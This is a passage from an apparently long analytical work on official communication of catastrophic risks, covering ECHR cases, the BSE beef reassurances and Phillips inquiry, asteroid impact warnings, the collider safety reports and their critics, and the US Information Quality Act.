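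In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) the Court applied similar reasoning to the right to life. In April 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip buried houses in the poor district of Istanbul below it, killing 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. Two years earlier, experts had warned the authorities that the tip had no protection against such an explosion. The Court particularly emphasised the public's right to information, because residents could not have been expected to know about the methane. It added that telling them would not have been enough without practical measures to make the site safe.

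In *Budayeva and Others v Russia* (2008), the Court extended the duty to natural hazards. Mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus in July 2000 and killed at least eight people. A state institute had asked local officials to repair a damaged dam that held back mud, and to set up observation posts to warn residents. The officials did neither, and people went back to their flats after the first slide without knowing that more might come. The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life. It gave states more latitude over natural disasters than over dangerous activities they license. It rejected the claim for lost property because nobody could show that repairing the dam would have saved it.

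All three dangers were local, and in each case officials already had a specific warning or knew that the site was hazardous. An applicant would find it much harder to show that a government broke the law by publishing too low a probability for a national catastrophe. A state can also satisfy the duty to inform and still leave people in danger. In *Case of Locascia and Others v. Italy* (2023), which concerned waste and pollution in Campania, the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had told residents about the risks of staying but had failed to strike a fair balance between the residents' interests and those of others, and that the pollution was continuing.

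None of the three earlier cases depended on how accurate an estimate has to be, because the authorities had said so little that there was no estimate to examine. On the Court's reasoning, an honest estimate that turned out wrong probably would not breach the duty, but a deliberately false statement probably would, since it would not give people what they need to judge the risk. The laws in this group mostly regulate whether and when officials speak. The clearest accuracy rule among them came later, in the European Union's 2003 directive on environmental information, which requires governments to ensure "so far as is within their power" that information they compile is up to date, accurate and comparable.

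### The National Research Council's test of a good message

In 1989 the National Research Council committee offered a standard for the content, but the standard had no legal force. The committee considered risk communication successful if it improves people's understanding and leaves them satisfied that they are adequately informed, within the limits of what is known. Many organisations instead count a message as successful if people do what the organisation wanted. The committee declined to help organisations achieve that, and warned that making official sources more credible and easier to understand could make matters worse if those sources only used the advantage to push their own views.

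A message can persuade everyone who hears it and still fail this test. The committee's chapter on problems gives an example from the early AIDS epidemic. American blood banks needed donors, and until 1982 they told the public that the blood supply was "safe", when they knew only that nobody had convincingly demonstrated a risk. Patients who believed them were misinformed about the state of the evidence.

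A false reassurance can leave people feeling well informed and so meet part of the test. The part about understanding is therefore more important, but measuring it requires establishing what the evidence supports. The committee trusted procedure more than wording. It criticised the usual sequence, in which experts assess a risk, managers decide what to do, and staff then draft a message for outsiders. It thought it dangerous for public relations staff to write such messages without the experts. By then, British ministers were issuing statements about beef that showed what could go wrong in drafting such messages.

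### What British ministers told the public about beef

Government vets in Britain identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It spread because farmers fed cattle on meal made from the remains of cattle and sheep. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for both the farming industry and much of food safety, a conflict of interest like the one that had compromised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on the disease.

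Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. The group relied largely on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that had been present in British sheep for over two centuries with no sign that people caught it. It added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this assessment was wrong. The government had already ordered the destruction of visibly sick cattle, and in November 1989 it banned the brain, spinal cord and certain other organs from human food because apparently healthy animals might carry the infection.

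For years, ministers and officials quoted the first half of Southwood's conclusion but seldom the second. In May 1990 a cat in Bristol was found to have died of a similar disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the death was a reason to doubt that BSE would behave like scrapie. That month the government's chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, told the public that beef "can be eaten safely by everyone", and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a burger in front of television cameras. As late as December 1995 the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that people could catch BSE or that eating beef caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the human disease that BSE most resembled.

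Major's statement was literally defensible but much less informative than it sounded. Diseases of this type can take ten years or more to produce symptoms. Doctors in the early 1990s would therefore have expected few or no human cases whether or not BSE could infect people, so the absence of cases was hardly evidence either way.

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that doctors had found a new form of CJD in ten people, all under 42. The government's scientific committee had concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban on using certain cattle organs in food. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef. Nobody knew how many people were already infected. In 2000, epidemiologists still could not rule out more than 100,000 deaths, although in the end fewer than 200 people in Britain died.

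### The Phillips inquiry: lying and mistaken reassurance

A new government announced a public inquiry in December 1997 under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. He sat with June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a pathologist and geneticist, according to the archived site of the BSE Inquiry (2000). By the time they reported in October 2000, more than 80 people had died or were dying and over 170,000 cattle had died or been destroyed. Their main finding on public information, given in the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), was that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE". Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry called the resulting "campaign of reassurance" a mistake.

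The BSE Inquiry compared the government's public statements with what the government knew at the time, so its criticism did not depend on whether the speakers believed what they said. It found that officials had not concealed the growing scientific doubts about the comparison with scrapie, but had never told the public that infection was now thought more likely. Some statements that beef was safe also did not mention that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs. The inquiry said these statements conveyed "not merely that beef was safe but that BSE was not transmissible".

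The inquiry found that officials had not explained the possible danger to the slaughterhouse workers and others who had to carry out the precautions, and that many applied them less rigorously because they believed there was no threat to human life. The reassurance depended on these precautions, but it helped to weaken them by omitting the reason for them. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had passed as fit to eat. An example with invented figures shows how much such lapses could matter. If removing the banned organs takes out 99% of the infectious material in an animal, and every slaughterhouse complies, 1% reaches the shops. If one in ten leaves the organs in, the proportion rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%, about eleven times as much.

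Inquiries held after a disaster tend to find that someone should have foreseen it. The Phillips inquiry mostly avoided this when judging the probability, since it did not blame the government for thinking the risk remote. Its finding about the missing qualifications would have been just as sound if nobody had fallen ill. The inquiry concluded that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Southwood was harsher about the ministry's motives, writing in *Too secret...too late* that it was too inclined to take a soft line with industry, and that this led to secrecy and over-optimistic readings of scientific advice.

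The inquiry also recommended that scientific advisory committees should not water down an assessment of risk "out of anxiety not to cause public alarm". It found that they had done so repeatedly, The Independent reported. The inquiry could not enforce its recommendations. In 2001, during Britain's foot and mouth epidemic, Ferguson-Smith said that the people handling the epidemic had overlooked the report, and Just Food quoted his fear that it would become a "£26m doorstop". After an earthquake in 2009, Italian courts had to consider whether an adviser could go to prison for a mistaken reassurance.

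### The Food Standards Agency's power to publish

The government had taken food safety away from MAFF before the inquiry reported. A May 1997 proposal by the nutritionist Philip James led to a white paper in January 1998, and Parliament created the Food Standards Agency in November 1999. The agency opened in April 2000. A government announcement on a University of Reading site described it as working at arm's length from ministers and answering to the UK's parliaments and assemblies.

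Section 19 of the *Food Standards Act 1999* allows the Food Standards Agency to publish its advice to ministers, the results of its monitoring and any other information it holds, without a minister's permission. It cannot publish where data protection law or another law forbids it, or where publication would be a contempt of court. It must also weigh the public interest in publishing against confidentiality, except where the information concerns how well inspectors and other enforcement authorities do their work. The government's explanatory notes to the Act describe the power as important to the agency's influence and independence. Ministers can reject the agency's advice, but according to the notes they "would normally be expected to explain their reasons".

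If such an agency had existed in 1989, its power would have made no difference to the Southwood report, because the government published the report in full, including the warning about extremely serious implications. Later speeches and press statements left out that warning. An agency could have corrected them in public, and after the cat died in 1990 it could have announced that it now thought human infection more likely, but only if it believed this and was willing to say so. Most of the government's advisers in 1990 also thought the risk was remote, and some committees softened their wording without any minister telling them to. An agency staffed by the same scientists might well have published the same reassurance with more authority.

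The power would probably have made the most difference in slaughterhouses. Local authorities were responsible for inspecting them until 1995, and the agency could have published their failures without weighing confidentiality on the authorities' behalf, although it would still have had to consider the interests of individual businesses. Shoppers would have learned from reports of spinal cord left in carcasses that the condition attached to "beef is safe" was not being met, and ministers would have come under pressure to enforce it. But the government's scientists traced the first human cases to beef eaten before the 1989 ban, so better information in the 1990s would have come too late for those people. The agency now runs the inspections in England and Wales itself, so if it exposed poor enforcement there, it would be reporting on its own staff.

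Section 19 also allows the Food Standards Agency to publish information but does not require it to. The agency does use this power or similar ones. Its *Section 42 advice* (2022) sets out what it told the trade department about new trade agreements. Publishing such advice is easier than contradicting ministers who have already told the public that the country's food is safe.

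## 1998 to 2010: asteroid impact warnings and safety reports on particle colliders

In March 1998 newspapers around the world reported an astronomer's warning that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, although it could not. Over the following years astronomers arranged for several groups to calculate the odds of an impact separately. In the same period, physicists had to answer fears that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. They relied on reports by experts the laboratories had chosen, and no later observation could show whether the probabilities in those reports were right.

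### The false warning about asteroid 1997 XF11

In December 1997 Jim Scotti, working at an observatory in Arizona, discovered 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across and large enough to threaten civilisation. Observers sent its positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects such observations for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). On 11 March 1998 the centre's director, Brian Marsden, announced that the asteroid would pass about 46,000 kilometres from the Earth in October 2028 and was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. A note for reporters added that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Marsden had not asked anyone outside the centre to check the calculation.

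Marsden gave no probability, but within two hours a colleague used his figures to calculate a chance of impact of at least 0.1%. The colleague compared the size of the Earth with a circle around the predicted position, but the asteroid's possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide, because astronomers knew the path of the orbit much better than they knew how far along it the asteroid would be. The strip passed close to the Earth but missed it.

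Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), found this out the same evening. They first had to ask Marsden for the latest positions, which he normally withheld for a month. They told colleagues that the probability was zero, but Marsden stood by his warning until the next afternoon, when another JPL astronomer found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) gave the new miss distance as 960,000 kilometres and said that Yeomans and Chodas had ruled out an impact before the photographs were found.

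Marsden thought his announcement had worked, because it had prompted the search for old photographs. In a talk published as *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) also calculated that the asteroid had had a chance of up to about one in 100,000 of hitting the Earth some years after 2028, until the photographs ruled that out too. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman, who had urged Marsden by telephone to compare notes with JPL, replied in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999) that observers had enough data by late December to rule out a collision in 2028, and that nobody had the job of doing the calculation. Chapman was involved in the dispute, but the Finnish astronomer Karri Muinonen confirmed the result using a different method, and Marsden conceded in his talk that a collision in 2028 would have required highly unusual circumstances.

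Chapman also criticised JPL for saying "zero" so early. Its team had plotted the strip in the wrong direction, though this did not affect the result, and Muinonen's preliminary upper limit on the odds of an impact was still as high as one in 50,000. Chapman argued that it is irresponsible to insist on calculated odds below about one in a billion, because the researcher is far more likely to have made a mistake than the event is to happen.

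### Review within 72 hours and the Torino scale

In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa found a chance of about one in a billion that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, would hit the Earth decades later. He handled the result more cautiously, giving several colleagues two weeks to check his paper before putting it on his website without an announcement. The editor of an internet newsletter found the paper and accused him of a cover-up, and newspapers reported the danger.

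The International Astronomical Union (IAU) then set up a faster review. According to its *Position Statement* (2001), astronomers who predicted a possible impact could send their data and calculations confidentially to a small team, which normally replied within 72 hours. The review was voluntary, and astronomers could publish regardless of the reviewers' conclusions. The five reviewers included Chodas, Yeomans, Milani and Muinonen. So few people could do these calculations that the reviewers had often made the predictions themselves.

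The first test came in November 2000. Chodas calculated that a small object called 2000 SG344 had a one in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2030, and reviewers in Italy, Finland and the United States confirmed the figure, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Space Object May Hit Earth in 2030, Astronomers Say* (2000). The IAU published it on 3 November. That afternoon an astronomer in Arizona found older images of the object that ruled out the impact, according to Yeomans, Chodas and Chesley (2000), in *Space object not really a threat to Earth in 2030*. CBS News' *Oops, Say Asteroid Watchers* told readers that the scientists had retracted their prediction. Unlike Marsden's warning, the figure for 2000 SG344 followed from the data used to calculate it, and the reviewers could not have known what the older images would show.

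Astronomers also wanted a simple way to tell the public how seriously to take a prediction. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the Torino scale, which astronomers endorsed at a meeting in Turin in June 1999. It combines the probability of an impact and the size of the object into a number from 0 (no meaningful danger) to 10 (a certain global catastrophe). Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction.

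A wrong probability can produce a wrong rating on the Torino Scale. Binzel rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 on an earlier five-point version because he used the odds implied by Marsden's announcement. The scale's wording also caused trouble. In 2000, level 1 meant that an object merited careful monitoring. Astronomers revised the scale in 2005, and The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale* now describes level 1 as "a routine discovery" that poses no unusual danger.

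### Why the odds for 2024 YR4 rose before they fell

Three centres now calculate impact odds separately: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies at JPL, the European Space Agency (ESA) coordination centre in Italy, and another Italian group, NEODyS. Each uses its own software and decides how much weight to give each observation, so an error like Marsden's would show up as a disagreement between them. But all three use positions from the Minor Planet Center, so a bad observation could distort all three results. The centres reduce this risk by comparing which data they trust and by excluding positions measured with outdated star catalogues.

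The hardest test of these arrangements was asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, and the centres soon estimated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's review of the episode, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), records that these first estimates were within 20% of one another. But the two centres in Italy put the asteroid at level 1 on the Torino scale and NASA put it at level 0, because the estimates were close to the boundary between the two levels.

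By 27 January 2025 all three centres put the probability of an Earth impact in 2032 above 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, notified the United Nations, the first time it had done so outside an exercise. The estimates peaked on 18 February, at 3.1% from NASA, 2.8% from ESA and 2.3% from NEODyS. By 20 February they were well below 1%, and further observations ruled out the impact.

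The estimated probability of an impact can rise and then fall to zero without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose that the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and that all of them are equally likely. If the Earth lies on the line, it covers a hundredth of it, so the probability of an impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to about 3%. It rises because astronomers have ruled out many of the paths that would miss, not because the asteroid has changed course. Once they shorten the line enough to leave the Earth off it, the probability falls to zero.

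Astronomers could not have corrected for this rise in advance. When the probability in the example was 1%, there was a 32% chance that the shorter line would still include the Earth, raising the probability to 3.1%, and a 68% chance that it would not, lowering the probability to 0%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is still about 1%.

However, they could have warned people that it might happen. On 22 January Chodas told colleagues that the figure might reach 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". NASA said little to the public at first because it did not want to dramatise the danger, although the centres' websites already showed the changing odds. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also meant a 99% chance of a miss.

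The fall to zero does not prove that the 3.1% estimate was right. According to Borzych, only one other object in 25 years had reached level 3, the asteroid Apophis, at 2.7% in 2004. If both peak figures were correct, there was a 94% chance that both asteroids would miss Earth, so two misses are almost no evidence of whether the estimates were well calibrated. Astronomers have better evidence for the method itself, because they can check each new observation of an asteroid against the position they calculated.

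After astronomers had ruled out an impact with the Earth, 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and EarthSky reported that NASA excluded a lunar impact on 5 March. The asteroid should pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon, give or take 800, and cannot hit the Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

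### The collider safety reports and Kent's objection

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashes the nuclei of gold atoms together at close to the speed of light. It is at Brookhaven, the US government laboratory that in 1957 had estimated the damage a reactor accident could cause. In 1999, shortly before the collider started, newspapers asked whether it could destroy the Earth. The main fear was that it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange matter" that would turn every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

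Brookhaven commissioned a report from four physicists, one of whom, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. A second group worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which was planning similar experiments. Both groups gave theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets should not exist, and both also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. Fast-moving nuclei from space, known as cosmic rays, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years and would have destroyed it if such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets.

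The physicists used this kind of evidence to calculate upper bounds, the highest probabilities of disaster that the evidence allowed. The CERN group's main bound was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Brookhaven's bounds ranged from 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. The report said even the weaker bounds left "a comfortable margin of error".

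Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that these bounds were not small for a disaster that would kill everyone. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied them by a world population of 6 billion to get the expected number of deaths. The CERN group's bound of 2 in 100 million allowed 120 deaths. Brookhaven's weakest bound allowed 600,000, or 60,000 after the calculation was refined. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same.

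He also found a clear error in the CERN group's claim that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The group's bound on the risk works out to 2 in a billion per year, and at that rate the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one.

Kent noted that an upper bound on the risk is not an estimate of it, and he thought there were good arguments that the true risk was small or zero. He objected to the claim that the evidence from nature was reassuring enough without the theory. The leader of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The Brookhaven group instead removed the phrase about a comfortable margin, said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and stressed that it found the theoretical arguments convincing on their own.

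Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the uncorrected version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003. By contrast, after the Lewis review of 1978, the US nuclear regulator had sent its correction to every known recipient of the faulty reactor study.

The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed beforehand how small the risk had to be. British rules on radioactive waste did not accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. A disaster that killed 6 billion would kill about a billion times as many, so Kent concluded that its yearly probability should be far below one in a million billion. Some of those involved at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid,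 about one in a billion per year. This limit is a million times higher than Kent's. Kent answered that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify imposing an avoidable one.

CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), started up in September 2008. CERN had again commissioned the safety report itself. Five physicists, most of them CERN staff, wrote it, and a committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council reviewed it. By then the main worry was that the machine might make microscopic black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the report, and another physicist, Steven Giddings, concluded in a separate paper that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

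### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A safety report can estimate the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows if it might not be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, and their probabilities add up. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is the probability that the argument is sound, P(A), multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe in that case, P(X|A). The same reasoning applies to a flawed argument, which gives:

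P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the published figure. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

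Uncertainty about a published risk of one in a billion is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it, because nearly any other figure would be higher.

As evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they examined them all as closely as the leading journals do. Physics may be more reliable, but in 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

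The safety case for RHIC also had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After allowing for this, they bounded the risk at one in a trillion per year, so the correction did not reveal a higher risk.

The formula follows from basic probability, but nobody knows how to measure P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues acknowledge this and offer their figures as an illustration. If P(X|not A) is one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total stays at about one in a billion. Many flaws would leave the Earth as safe as before, as the one found in 2005 probably did. The formula therefore shows that a published figure of one in a billion cannot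 be taken at face value, but it does not show how much higher the real risk is.

Physicists have mostly replied that some disasters conflict so clearly with established physics that giving them a probability is meaningless. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the first atomic bomb, took this view when Kent asked him about the old fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a figure can hold only if the physics is right, because the chance of an undetected mistake is certainly larger.

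Giddings and Mangano gave a better answer because they made three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. They first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge, and would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. If that was also wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics and the same two authors, so the real chance is probably higher. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but still wanted a group that included experts from outside physics to do more work before the collider ran.

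### Johnson on agencies, courts and politics

In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2016) asked who in the United States could have made Brookhaven answer such criticisms. He found that the decision to run the experiment rested almost entirely with the agency that wanted to run it. US regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person, but the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, went ahead when one model had allowed up to a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. That figure was the weakest of several upper bounds, so the comparison is a little unfair, but no outside body had to decide whether it was good enough. Johnson adds that the laboratory later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

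He argues that agencies judge their own experiments badly because they have an interest in going ahead and because scientists, like other people, misjudge risks in work they care about. He expects little help from politicians, who find it hard to take a danger seriously when it sounds like science fiction.

The courts are also poorly placed to help. Citizens can generally sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion, and it provides only for compensation after the harm, which would be no use after a disaster that killed everyone. The Administrative Procedure Act was written mainly for agencies that make rules and decide cases, and barely covers those that run experiments. In 2008, two men sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction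 and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, so neither court decided whether the safety report was right.

Johnson wants judges to review such decisions without deferring to the agency. A judge could establish who had chosen the authors, whether they had a stake in the experiment, and whether the agency had told the public about corrections. Checking 30 steps of particle physics would be harder, and a judge might stop a harmless experiment because its opponents were persuasive. Kent's proposal would require less legal change. Governments would agree on an acceptable limit on risk well before an experiment, and experts with no stake in it would join the debate over whether the limit had been met. Ord and colleagues suggest having a second team argue that the experiment is dangerous, with the two teams criticising each other's work in turn.

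## From 2001: the right to demand correction of US government information

Under the Information Quality Act, people can ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, and appeal if it refuses. This formal process had been available for six months in April 2003, when Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to an uncorrected safety report on its collider.

Congress passed the Information Quality Act without hearings, as a rider (a provision attached to an unrelated bill) to the budget for 2001. It became law on 21 December 2000. Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist and former White House budget official whose clients had included the tobacco company Philip Morris, helped to draft it. The Act required agencies to maximise the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of what they tell the public (Funk and Lubbers, *Information Quality Act*), but it did not define these words.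 It told the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to write guidelines, and each agency then had to write its own (Copeland and Simpson, *The Information Quality Act*, 2004).

### What counts as good information

In the final guidelines, OMB (2002) treated quality as a combination of utility, integrity and objectivity. Utility means that the information is useful to its intended users. Integrity means that it is protected from tampering. Objectivity means that the facts are accurate and reliable, and that the agency presents them clearly, completely and in context. The summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study would probably have failed on presentation even if every number in it had been right, because its charts left out deaths from cancer.

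Information has to pass a stricter test if it is "influential", meaning that an agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to repeat the analysis and get a similar result. This rule addresses the Lewis review's complaint in 1978 that nobody could trace a calculation through the reactor study. It does not address mistaken assumptions, because everyone who repeats the calculation will get the same wrong answer.

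For risks to health, safety and the environment, the guidelines require agencies to adopt or adapt a standard from the 1996 drinking water law. The standard calls for a central estimate of the risk, upper and lower bounds, the significant uncertainties, and any peer-reviewed studies that do not support the estimate. Few official statements about catastrophes contain all of these, and agencies have considerable discretion because they may adapt the standard.

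In December 2004 OMB added a bulletin requiring agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed before they publish it, with an exemption for urgent health and safety messages. The rules are stricter for "highly influential" assessments. OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025) defines these as assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. For these, the agency must normally use reviewers from outside its own staff, publish their report and respond to it in writing.

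### From request to appeal

A person requesting a correction identifies the statement, explains how it breaches the guidelines and says what should replace it. The requester bears the burden of proof. The agency that published the statement decides whether to correct it, and a requester who disagrees can ask the agency to reconsider. Agencies must post the requests and their answers online.

The process covers technical information but not the policy based on it. It also excludes press releases, where many false reassurances appear, so it would not have applied to the one in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) praised its reactor study.

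Agencies were often slow to answer. Vought (2019) tried to speed them up with the memorandum *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*. Under it, an agency may not take more than 120 days to answer a request unless the requester agrees (NIST, 2019). Agencies also had to answer point by point, have different staff decide appeals, and show OMB their draft answers. Nine months later, the Competitive Enterprise Institute complained in its *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) that two agencies had not complied when handling its requests. The institute, a think tank that opposes most environmental regulation, was one of the Act's earliest users.

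Its best-known request concerned climate change. In November 2000 a federal research programme had published the first National Assessment of how a warmer climate could affect the United States. In February 2003 the institute asked the White House science office to stop distributing it. The institute argued that the two climate models behind the assessment reproduced past American temperatures no better than random numbers would. The assessment had presented the models' results as plausible scenarios, not predictions. The science office did not withdraw it, and in August the institute sued. The institute dropped the case in November, and the programme added a notice to its website that the assessment had not gone through the science office's information quality guidelines, which had not existed when it was published. Nobody with authority ruled on whether the models were good enough.

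### What the courts have held

Because the institute settled, no judge decided whether it had a right to sue. That question soon came up in a case brought by the Salt Institute, a trade body, and the US Chamber of Commerce. They had asked a federal health agency to correct its statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, but the agency refused and then rejected their appeal. In *Salt Institute v Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives outsiders no legal right to accurate information, so the two groups had suffered no injury that a court could remedy.

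In *Prime Time International v Vilsack* (2010), the appeals court in Washington ruled against a tobacco company on narrower grounds, holding that OMB could exclude an agency's decisions in individual cases from the guidelines. Some lawyers thought this left room for other lawsuits, but in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v EPA* (2015) the same court agreed that the Act creates no rights for outsiders. In *Harkonen v Department of Justice* (2015), an appeals court in California upheld the exclusion of press releases.

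In practice, the agency accused of the error makes the final decision on whether to correct it. OMB can press the agency to reconsider, but OMB answers to the same president. Britain later set up a regulator for official statistics that is separate from the departments it criticises.

### Who uses the Act

Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 87 correction requests to 30 agencies in the budget years 2010 to 2014, or about 17 a year (*Information Quality Act*, 2015). Three agencies, responsible for the environment, health, and public lands and wildlife, received 61 of them. Trade associations and advocacy organisations filed 50, private citizens 16 and businesses 13. Agencies did not make the requested correction in 59 cases, but they dealt with 15 of those through another procedure.

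Hardly any correction requests seem to have concerned nuclear accidents. The NRC's *Information Quality* page lists no requests from 2003 to 2022. People who distrust the agency's figures probably prefer to dispute them in licensing hearings or in court, although the agency may simply have published nothing worth challenging in those 20 years.

People do ask for corrections when a mistake costs them money and someone has to respond. In the Act's early years, the federal emergency agency reported 24,433 revisions to its flood insurance maps as corrections. OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository* leaves them out of the totals because they did not arise from the Act. Owners had long been able to challenge the maps through a separate procedure, and they had reason to, because a house's place on the map can decide whether its owner must buy insurance.

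Critics say that the Act mainly helps industry to delay regulation. They usually cite the weedkiller atrazine. In November 2002 farm groups and a centre run by Tozzi challenged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over evidence that atrazine disrupted frogs' hormones, arguing that no accepted test for such effects existed. Two months later the EPA said, for much the same reason, that it could not yet regulate atrazine on the basis of hormone disruption. It is not clear how far the request caused this. *Four New (Old) Ways the White House is Trying to Restrict Science* (Rosenberg, 2019) called the 2019 memorandum a rehash of earlier attempts to favour regulated industry. The Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the memorandum, particularly its demand for more openness about influential information.

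Defenders reply that anyone may file, and some environmentalists have done so successfully. In 2004 a federal biologist and a campaign group challenged the data the Fish and Wildlife Service used on the Florida panther, which contained errors that made building on panther habitat look less harmful than it was. The Service conceded several of the errors in 2005. The auditors' figures can't settle the argument, because the auditors counted trade associations and advocacy groups in one category.

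Giving everyone the right to request corrections also does not mean that everyone will use it equally. Suppose that 20 official risk figures are too high and 20 are too low. Companies facing regulation have a reason to look for the ones that are too high, and they get half of them corrected. Nobody challenges the ones that are too low. Although every correction was right, 10 figures are still too high and 20 are still too low, so the figures as a whole now understate the danger. The imbalance is probably worse for catastrophes, since most of the people who would be harmed do not know it and have no trade association to request corrections for them.

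### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal science to be, among other things, reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. Few scientists object to that list, and much of it repeats the 2002 guidelines. Unlike those guidelines, the order gives enforcement to a senior appointee named by each agency head. The appointee oversees complaints of violations, can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline.

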